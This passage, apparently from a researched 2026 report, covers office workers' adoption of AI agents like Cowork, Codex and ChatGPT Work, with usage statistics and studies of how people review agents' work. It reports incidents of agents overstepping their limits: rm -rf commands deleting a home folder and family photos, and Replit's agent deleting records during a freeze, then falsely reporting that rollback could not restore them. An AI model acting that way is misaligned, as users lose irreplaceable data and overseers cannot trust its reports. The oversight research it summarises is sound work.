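4. Claude reads the amounts and writes code that builds the spreadsheet. The screen shows the current step, and she can send a correction. With a large batch, Claude may divide the receipts among subagents.
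5. One receipt is too faded to read. Claude asks her about it, and the question reaches her phone.
6. The finished spreadsheet appears in the session for her to preview and download. It contains working formulas, so if she corrects an amount, the total changes too.

If Claude misreads $18.50 on a receipt as $13.50, the total will be $5 short even though the formulas add correctly. She can find the mistake only by comparing the rows with the photographs, which is much easier if each row includes the name of its image file.

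She should ask for those names at the start. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that the service saves the files Claude delivers but not its working files. If the only list that matches amounts to photographs was a working file, it disappears when the session ends.

She could also schedule the report for the first of each month. Scheduled tasks run even when her computer is off, but the task could not then open a folder on it. To get the report without leaving the desktop app open, she would have to keep the receipts in an online storage service that Claude can reach.

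### Skills, connectors and OpenAI's role plugins

To avoid explaining the parking rule again next month, the owner can put it in a skill, a reusable package of instructions, files and scripts for one kind of task. Hers might also contain the accountant's categories, a blank spreadsheet and a short script that checks for duplicate receipts. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard in December, so that the same skill could work with other companies' agents. A connector gives the agent access to an outside account, such as her email.

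OpenAI used similar packages to reach office workers. Neowin reported that when OpenAI added plugins to Codex, it recommended skills for an individual's workflow and plugins for sharing skills and app connections across a team. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) announced six plugins for particular jobs: data analysis, creative production, sales, product design, stock investing and investment banking. Together they included 62 apps and 110 skills. By then, according to OpenAI, about a fifth of Codex users were not developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI extends Codex with productivity tools for nontechnical users* (2026) noted that Anthropic had added similar features to Cowork five months earlier.

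With the sales plugin, a user can ask Codex to find the most promising customers, prepare for a meeting with one of them and update the customer's record afterwards. She doesn't have to write detailed instructions, but somebody else has decided what makes a customer promising, and she may never open the skill to find out. If the skill ranks customers by the size of their last order, a café that buys a little every week will rank near the bottom.

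Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that some plugins contain programs as well as advice, and that these programs run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other software she installs. In August, Anthropic began to let organisations on its Enterprise plan scan third-party skills and plugins for malicious content. Anthropic tells other users to choose verified extensions and check carefully what permissions they request.

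OpenAI's June release also let users attach comments to parts of documents, spreadsheets and slides, as programmers could already do with lines of code. A user can highlight a claim in an investment report and ask where it came from, or mark one chart and ask for a clearer label. This suits people who can recognise a bad chart but could not describe the code that drew it. Another new feature, Sites, lets Codex turn a plan or a set of figures into a small web app for colleagues, so an office worker can build software without setting out to.

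### ChatGPT Work and the other companies

On 9 July, OpenAI put the technology behind Codex into ChatGPT. The resulting tool, ChatGPT Work, collects information from a user's apps and files, turns it into documents, spreadsheets or slides, and can work on a project for hours. Even free accounts can use it on the desktop.

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Work cut the time its own finance team spends on month-end accounts and forecasting from days to hours, but it gives no figures for mistakes or for the time people spent checking. On the day Cowork came out, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) cautioned that data still showed companies struggling to see productivity gains from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest that newcomers start with a task they already know well, and this advice is more useful than OpenAI's success stories.

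*Tools That Changed How I Work* (2026), an April podcast episode from AI Transformation Lab, compared how three companies packaged their agents. Google put everything together in Antigravity, its coding product, and OpenAI was consolidating its tools in Codex. Anthropic kept chat, Cowork and code in separate tabs. By September, OpenAI had moved Codex into ChatGPT, and Anthropic had begun to remove the choice between chat and Cowork. Both companies now let users describe a task in an ordinary message box.

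Microsoft had tried out much of this in 2025 with Magentic-UI. Rival companies' agents now also work inside its office programs. Since July, Claude has been able to send email, manage calendars and update files in Microsoft 365 if the organisation's administrators allow it.

### Running several office tasks at once

From the start, Cowork users could hand over new tasks without waiting for earlier ones to finish, which Anthropic compared to leaving messages for a coworker. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas guide *Using Claude Cowork* describes several projects running at the same time, each in its own workspace. Cowork can also split one large task among subagents.

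ChatGPT Work is designed for long projects and scheduled tasks that run in the background. A user can start one from her phone, check on it between meetings and return to it at her desk. The desktop app also includes Codex, with its project list and review tools, but those tools are meant for users who want to inspect code.

Tasks in separate workspaces can still clash. Suppose the owner has one task correcting suppliers' addresses and another adding their new prices, and both change the same spreadsheet in a connected folder. An ordinary folder has no merge step like git's, so whichever task saves last may overwrite the other's changes. She can avoid this by giving each task its own copy, but then she has to combine the two spreadsheets herself.

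Keeping track of many tasks is also harder in some ways than in the programmers' tools. Cowork sends a notification when a task finishes or needs an answer, but users can search past cloud sessions only by title, so six sessions called "Expense report" would be hard to tell apart. Usage limits also discourage parallel sessions, because each step uses some of the subscriber's allowance. Anthropic advises people who often reach their limits to group related work into one task.

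### Commands that the user cannot read

When Willison tested Cowork, he asked about drafts he had started in the last three months. Claude ran a command with the option `-mtime -90`, which selects files *changed* in the last 90 days. This would include a two-year-old draft if he had edited it last week. Cowork showed a plain description with the command, "Find draft files modified in the last 90 days", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference without knowing any code.

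The difference did not matter in that case. But suppose the shop owner asks Claude to delete files she has not used for a year, and it selects files she has not changed for a year. It would delete her list of wholesale prices, which she reads every week but never edits. "Delete old unused files" would describe her request accurately enough, and only the command would show that Claude was selecting files by when they were last changed.

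Sometimes the dangerous part is tiny. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation of how Claude Code had deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm` deletes files, and `-rf` makes it delete folders and everything in them without a confirmation prompt. The first three names are ordinary project folders, but the last two characters, `~/`, mean the user's entire home folder. Someone who has never seen that symbol can't catch the mistake, and even someone who knows it can miss it in a long series of commands.

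Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for non-technical users, tells them never to let Claude do something they do not understand, but to stop it and ask for an explanation first. Anthropic's safety guide is less strict. It tells Cowork users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" but should watch for warning signs, such as Claude opening files they did not mention. This is more realistic for people who have handed over a job so they can do something else, but it would not have helped with `~/`, since the first visible sign would probably have been missing files. Asking for an explanation can also fail, because an agent that has misunderstood what a folder contains will explain the command with the same misunderstanding.

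### The family photographs

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, lost a folder of family photographs this way while Cowork was still new. He had asked Claude to organise his wife's desktop and given it permission to delete temporary Office files, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. Claude then ran `rm -rf` on a folder it took to be empty. The folder held 15 years of photographs, more than 15,000 according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

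The permission did not protect him because he had agreed to the command's purpose, but the command did something else. If the prompt had shown the number of files and a few of their names, he probably would not have approved it.

The photographs were not in the computer's trash, because deleting files with a command bypasses it. There was no local backup, and iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already copied the deletion. Apple's support staff told him about a feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photographs back. The story rests on Davidov's own posts, including a screenshot of Claude's admission, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists it as an allegation. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* calls Davidov a developer, so he may have known more about such commands than most Cowork users.

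Anthropic warned at launch that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misinterpret instructions. Cowork now asks for explicit permission before permanently deleting a file. Anthropic promises on its product page that deleting anything requires the user's approval, but the safety guide includes an exception for computer use. When Claude works by clicking on the screen, it can delete files, including those outside the connected folders, through any app the user has approved without triggering the deletion prompt.

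Overwriting a file can destroy data without deleting the file. For example, if Claude saves a faulty report over the owner's only copy of last year's accounts, the old figures are lost.

### The Replit database

Replit's agent builds and runs apps for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it on an app with a live database. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then wrongly told him that the rollback function could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

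The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model, which de Macedo considers the weakest kind of control. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but this is more text from the same model and poor evidence of why it ran the commands.

For someone who does not program, the false report about recovery may be the more worrying part. She depends on the agent to tell her what has happened and what she can do about it. If she believes the data is gone, she may start to rebuild it by hand, or keep working until the backup expires. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. He had earlier concluded that the service was not ready, especially for its intended non-technical users, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database.

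Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the user cannot read a command and the agent ignores her instructions.

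### Undoing work outside a code repository

Programmers can usually recover from a bad edit because git keeps the earlier versions they have saved. Office work is a mixture, and how easily a person can reverse a mistake depends on where the agent made it:

| What the agent did | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Changed code that was saved in git | Restore the earlier version |
| Saved over a spreadsheet in an ordinary folder | Look for a backup, or for an older version if the storage service keeps them |
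| Deleted a folder with a command | Look for a backup, since the trash will be empty |
| Changed a customer's record in a sales system | Re-enter the old details, if anyone still has them |
| Sent an email | Send a correction |

Product Talk tells readers that Claude "has no undo button". The claim is too strong for Claude Code, which saves a copy of a file before editing it, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone who doesn't know which of their files have copies.

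Replit takes snapshots for its users, and its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes them as covering the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Going back to a snapshot also removes later edits and database changes, according to documentation that The Stack quoted. If a shop took twelve orders after the snapshot, restoring the database to undo a later mistake could erase those orders.

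Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Code deleted both a developer's database, which held two and a half years of records, and its snapshots. Synchronised storage has a similar weakness, as Davidov discovered, because it copies deletions as well as new files. An agent cannot delete backups on a drive that the owner unplugs after each backup.

She can also limit which files the agent can damage. Anthropic suggests a dedicated working folder, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises connecting only the folders a task needs and keeping financial records out of them. That advice is hard to follow for an expense report. Anthropic also warns against sharing financial documents, yet it lists expense reports and quarterly spending reviews as example uses of Cowork, and in November it began letting American subscribers link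 their bank accounts to Claude. A folder with copies of one month's receipts is a reasonable compromise. It still exposes the information on the receipts, but a bad command can't damage the originals.

The agent can stop one step before an action that cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of a scheduled task that prepares a briefing at six in the morning and leaves the follow-up email as a draft. The user needs no technical knowledge to judge the draft. She can handle deletion the same way by asking Claude to move unwanted files into a "To delete" folder, which she checks and empties herself.

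## Who now uses agents and builds software with them

By the summer of 2026, office workers could choose among several agents that had begun as programmers' tools, including Cowork and ChatGPT Work. According to figures from the companies that sell them, non-programmers are adopting these agents faster than programmers, but programmers are still the larger group wherever the companies have counted both.

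### OpenAI's study of Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of Codex users up to June 2026: people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. A model labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use, without the researchers reading any messages. Users counted as developers if software development was their most common label over 30 days.

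The labels therefore describe what people do with Codex, which may differ from their jobs. A lawyer who mostly asks for scripts counts as a developer. In a small sample of employees, the labels matched the job titles of more than 90% of engineers and of sales staff, but jobs that mix coding with other work are probably harder to label.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, highlights the growth in users who are not developers. The paper adds figures on how widely and how heavily each group uses Codex:

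| Measure | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in non-developer users since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

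"Active users" here means people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex. The last two rows cover one week in June.

Of the three groups, OpenAI's staff show the slowest growth but by far the widest use. OpenAI attributes the slower growth to a high starting point. The other two groups started low because in August 2025 Codex was four months old and few people outside programming had a reason to try it. Every group starts at 1 on the growth chart, so readers cannot tell how many people a 137-fold increase represents.

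The starting numbers may also be too low. According to a note in the paper, each user's label in the growth chart comes from the 30 days before 11 June 2026, so someone who tried Codex for office work in August 2025 and soon gave it up would have no label. If the researchers applied these labels to the whole period, they left such people out of the starting numbers, which would make growth look faster than it was.

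Outside OpenAI, most Codex users are still developers. If we add up the paper's detailed categories, developers make up roughly two thirds of users in organisations and three fifths of individual users. OpenAI's announcements give non-developers a smaller share, about a fifth, probably because they define the groups differently. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that the number of knowledge workers using Codex is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. In July, OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users, of whom more than 1 million used Codex for work outside software development.

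### Why fast growth can leave a small share

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a report on the company's business customers, shows that between February and June 2026 the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering.

If a group of companies had 1,000 engineers and 2 lawyers using Codex in February (invented numbers), it would have 5,000 engineers and 216 lawyers using it by June at OpenAI's growth rates. The number of lawyers would have grown 108-fold and the number of engineers fivefold, but the companies would have added 4,000 engineers and only 214 lawyers, and lawyers would be about 4% of the total. In Johnston and colleagues' categories, legal and policy workers were 0.6% of Codex users in organisations.

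A few heavy users can also make it look as if a whole profession has changed. Among legal staff in organisations, Codex produced 17.6% of all the tokens that ChatGPT and Codex generated, but only 1.9% of the average person's. If nine lawyers use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, and a tenth uses only Codex and generates 9,000, Codex accounts for half of the tokens even though only one lawyer uses it. The gap is also wide among engineers, where Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens but 26.8% of the average engineer's.

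Companies differ in the same way. OpenAI ranked its business customers by tokens per user and compared the top tenth with a tenth in the middle. The top companies generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in January and 8.3 times as many in June. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

### How much of the work is software

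Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through the company's programming interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample contained almost a million tool calls, but Anthropic says it overrepresents long coding jobs because they involve more calls. An agent that repairs a program may open and edit files dozens of times, while one that sends a meeting reminder may need two calls.

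In a newer OpenAI sample of more than 10 million messages from business customers, coding and the operation of systems and agents together made up nearly 75% of the messages to agents. OpenAI counted messages from its own customers and included a broader category of work, so this figure doesn't show that software's share has risen since February. Nontechnical staff also use agents for technical work. Designers devoted almost 60% of their agent messages to coding, and recruiters devoted 32% of theirs to the operation of systems and agents.

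The picture is very different for a product aimed at office workers. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions from May by the kind of work:

| Work done in Cowork | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Writing and other content | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software systems | 7.0% |
| Research | 6.4% |
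| Data analysis | 5.8% |

The first category is large partly because it includes finance, human resources and other functions that have no separate category. Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it sampled each hour, so the figures don't measure how much people use Cowork overall. They suggest that people who choose an office agent mostly give it office work.

Classifying tasks does not identify the people doing them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users for its June economic index. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions involved management tasks. A manager who asks for a sales chart, for example, would not be counted as a manager in a tally of tasks. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents, similar to those jobs' share of Claude use, compared with 4% of American employment.

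At OpenAI, more than a quarter of the Codex work by staff in business functions, measured in tokens, was engineering or coding. An accountant might have an agent write a program that combines two sets of figures, a job she would once have passed to an engineer. Coding may be a smaller share of the tasks these employees assign, because a program can take far more tokens than a short memo.

Some evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for signs of coding agents in GitHub projects and found that their use had grown rapidly since March 2025, with a sizeable proportion of projects using them throughout their work. This supports the companies' account of programmers, but the study doesn't cover tasks such as preparing expense reports, which leave no trace on GitHub.

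### The heaviest users and the longest tasks

OpenAI reports that its heaviest users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. In the paper, the 99th percentile among OpenAI's staff is about 71 hours. The total can exceed 24 because it adds up the hours of agents running simultaneously, so 71 hours could mean about three agents running day and night or about nine running through an eight-hour working day. The median employee's total was 2.5 hours.

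An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a person's work, because it can include pauses of up to 30 minutes between the agent's responses. The number of agent-hours also rises if the agent is slow, much as Olsen and Wood's robots had a higher fan-out at half speed.

Johnston and colleagues used a small model to estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete users' requests without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours, compared with 25.6% in May 2026.

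The researchers took these requests from a random 0.1% of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. They checked the model's time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, against the average time of the five fastest solvers. The correlation was 0.65, which is fairly good agreement. But competition problems are short and self-contained, so the check provides little evidence about whether the model can estimate how long it takes to do work such as reconciling a company's accounts.

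The share of people who made *at least one* long request also depends on how often they use Codex. If one request in a hundred is for more than eight hours of work, someone who makes 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of making a long one, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. The share could therefore rise a good deal without any change in the kind of work people request. The estimates also describe the work users requested, whether or not the agent completed it.

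OpenAI studied its own product and, for some results, its own staff. Two of the paper's six authors hold university posts and worked on it as paid contractors, while the other four list OpenAI as an employer. The Next Web pointed out that every statistic comes from a company with a direct financial interest in promoting Codex. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI is an unusual workplace. Its employees have no limits on their use of AI, and the company ran training sessions while the legal and recruiting teams were switching to Codex. Median token output in the legal team rose 13-fold between November and June, but nobody measured whether the legal work improved.

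Anthropic has seen something similar among its own employees. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by staff. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Code per person and sales per representative also rose. These are better evidence of useful work than token counts, though the volume of code can also grow without the code becoming more useful.

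### AI use among employees generally

Surveys of workers are not limited to one company's customers. According to Gallup, 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Kemp reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that the previous quarter's figures were 15%, 30% and 52%.

Gallup counts any use of AI, including a quick question to a chatbot, so the share of employees who use agents every day is presumably lower than 16%. A one-point rise in daily use is compatible with OpenAI's very large growth figures because an employee who switches from ChatGPT to Codex adds to OpenAI's count of agent users without changing Gallup's figure.

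Access to an agent may also do little until a company changes how people work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise roles around AI. They also described few layoffs but less hiring. Because all the companies were Anthropic's customers, the sample probably excludes those that tried agents and dropped them.

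### Reviewing a very large rewrite

OpenAI says many developers now set up tasks, direct agents and review the results instead of writing code by hand. On a very large job, one person may be unable to review everything.

Suppose an engineer has agents rewrite a 500,000-line program in another programming language, and the work takes three months. Reading the new code once would take her 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, at 500 lines an hour, which is quick for careful reading.

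She would therefore have to rely heavily on tests, other automated checks and colleagues. She would also need to know which tests to run and how to investigate when one failed.

Rewrites are well suited to this because the old program already shows most of what the new one should do, and engineers can give both the same input and compare the results. A program built from scratch has no such model, so the shop owner, for example, would have to describe how her loyalty scheme should work.

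Published accounts of large rewrites may make them look easier than they are, since people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned.

### Success among people outside software jobs

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares programmers with other people who write software through an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In about 70% of sessions, a model could infer the user's occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. Its instructions were not to treat coding itself as a sign of a programming job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts would count as a lawyer.

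Anthropic's strictest measure, verified success, required a model to judge that the user had achieved their aim and the record to contain firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

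Knowing the subject made more difference to success than having a software job. Anthropic rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to follow. After adjusting for the type of work, its estimated value and other factors, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of sessions with novices and 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or above.

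Novices also had more trouble recovering from problems. Among sessions that ran into difficulty, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. By this standard, the shop owner might do well with a script that sorts her expenses but badly with her website, although she can't read the code for either.

The small gap between occupations probably overstates how well non-programmers in general would do. Those in the study had chosen to use Claude Code, a tool for programmers, so they may be more technical than most people in their jobs. The measure of success also depends partly on what users notice and report. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

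Users can be satisfied with an agent's work and still miss its errors. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher, Hall, who had an agent update an academic paper. The agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new version with little prompting. A graduate student whom Hall hired to check the work by hand found that the agent had missed some data and coded some incorrectly. Hall concluded that the agent needed close supervision from someone with doctoral-level expertise.

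### Security and upkeep after the first version

Anthropic could not see whether people went on to use the code from these sessions, and OpenAI's usage figures do not cover this either. The studies therefore do not show how often software built by non-programmers exposes private data or stops working. Individual failures such as the deleted Replit database show that serious harm can happen, but not how common it is.

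A program can pass its author's test and still be unsafe. Suppose the shop owner uses Sites, OpenAI's feature for making small web apps, to build a page where customers type in a membership number and see their loyalty points. She enters her own number, sees the right balance and tells the agent it works. Under Anthropic's definition, her confirmation could make this a verified success. But if the page doesn't check who is entering the number, a stranger could type in other numbers and read other customers' details. She would not discover this flaw by using the page as intended. Sites lets users publish an app at a public web address, so people far outside the shop could exploit it.

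The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months of Anthropic's study. The drop is encouraging, but it may not mean that the software needs less upkeep, because the mix of users and tasks also changed and faults that nobody notices don't lead to repair sessions.

Say the shop's payment service changes the format of its sales records a year later, and new purchases stop earning points. The owner starts a new session, but the agent doesn't remember her explaining that points expire after 12 months. It has to work out the rule from the code, or from notes if she asked for any. She can partly protect herself by keeping a list of a few invented customers, their purchases and the points each should have, and checking the software's balances against it after every change. The list would reveal a wrong balance, but she would still need someone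 to tell her that strangers can look up her customers.

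## How people check agents' work, and what they miss

An experienced programmer could find the flaw in the loyalty page by reading its code, but might not read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for work at least weekly. One approved every line an agent wrote. Others relied on the plan, the test results or a quick look at the summary.

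Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what checking involves than to how common each habit is now.

### Limits, plans, monitoring and review

Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions that described the project. The researchers call this a priori control. One developer considered the instruction file the most important asset and kept improving it, while another had hardly changed the default settings.

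In co-planning, the developer and the agent agree on how to do a job before the agent starts. Developers broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and one wrote the central few lines by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point. Developers found it hard to know how much to spell out. One described asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that takes this literally adds a stop at T, but the developer would expect a setting for the length of the stop.

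Hardly anyone watched the agent as it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the few who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is probably partly because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and there was little to watch. Correcting an agent mid-task also worked badly. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. This fits the experiment by Long and colleagues, in which a better dashboard did not significantly improve people's success in redirecting agents.

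The developers talked most about post hoc review, which they did after the agent had finished. They reviewed some projects more strictly than others. One sometimes reviewed an agent's changes to established software more strictly than a colleague's, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. An agent's code is slow to review because the reviewer didn't write it. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change just a font size. The developer also has to review the code again after each correction, because the agent may have altered other parts of it. If a review takes 10 minutes and the code needs two rounds of repairs, the developer spends half an hour reviewing it.

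The shop owner can't review the code of her loyalty page, so limits and plans matter more for her. She can tell the agent at the start that only the customer may see their balance, but she has to realize that someone else might look at it.

### Four shortcuts in review

The developers could not read everything, so they used shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but each shortcut depends on an assumption that is sometimes false.

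Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it then did. A plan is much shorter than the code, and reading it can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. It does not show whether the agent departed from the plan or carried out a sensible step badly. The plan can also leave out the same things as the code. For example, "Look up the balance by membership number" accurately describes the loyalty page but does not mention that the page should check who is asking.

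People also relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One developer thought that if people could guarantee good tests and a complete specification, they would never need to look at it. That is hard to guarantee, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. When the owner tested her loyalty page, for example, she never tried a stranger's number. If the agent wrote the tests, they may also contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

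Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file, but it is likely to miss a wrong number in an otherwise normal line. The explanations are also unreliable. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, while sounding as confident as usual. Another asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change, which made the structure easier to see, but the diagram could also be wrong.

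The last shortcut was to trust the agent with unfamiliar work. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This shortcut fails where people most need a check, because someone who doesn't know the language can't tell plausible code from correct code. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident if they agreed. Agreement is good evidence when the agents are likely to make different mistakes, but if both read the same outdated price list, they will agree on the wrong price.

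### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an agent's faulty code passes its tests. Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debate, co-wrote the paper. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In one, the agent had to total a member's charges, distinguishing between approved, refunded and cancelled amounts.

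The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each person received code six times: twice it was correct, twice it visibly failed the automatic checks, and twice it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

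Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded. A person deciding whether to accept an agent's work may therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this less than usual?" than by asking "Do I feel sure?"

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent 62% of the time not typing in the tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in the others. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, so software that treats pauses as inattention could misjudge the most careful reviewers. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers with a coding agent, similarly cautions that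 measures of activity do not show how well people checked their work.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but a single correct result afterward may be enough to make them less alert again. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so its exact size means little.

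Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice may account for some of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed, even after they saw what they had missed.

Warnings do not always work. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which a coding agent inserted malicious code. Most of the developers (94%) failed to detect it, and 56% accepted it even with explicit warnings.

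### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, but Anthropic has data on how people's supervision of Claude Code changes over hundreds of sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

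Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve actions one by one and can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which suggests that many users were following the work. A user who reads the output and occasionally interrupts may well be supervising the agent better than one who approves every action by reflex.

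But people who supervise less could produce the same figures. Suppose a new user interrupts in 5 of 100 turns and refuses an action in 10 others, while an experienced user interrupts in 9 of 100 and gets no prompts to refuse (the number of refusals is made up). The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but steps in less overall, 9 times instead of 15.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. Users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, because they already had enough help in 7%, and because they wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct Claude or give it missing information in only about 3% of turns.

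The experienced users may have been different from the start. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting they never wanted.

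Even a perfect count of interruptions would not show how many errors people missed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,259 traces of agents doing web and office tasks and identified 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these by themselves, so interrupting at one of them might have saved some time but was not necessary. The other 678 needed a person to intervene. An interruption rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

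Anthropic's data on its own staff has the same problem. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic presents this fall as encouraging, but it also presents the rise in interruptions among its customers as encouraging. The staff figure is more convincing because Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled over the same period. The customer figures come with no similar measure of results.

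Experienced users have clearly changed how they supervise agents, but little evidence here shows that they have become better at it, and Dissanayake and colleagues' finding about experience with agents gives some reason to doubt it. Interrupting also suits some tasks better than others. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. In early January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

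Sometimes the agent asks the person for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the model detects that it is unsure. The Harlow subagent, which picked the older of two price lists, would have needed to detect its uncertainty and to have a way to ask.

### Three studies of trace displays

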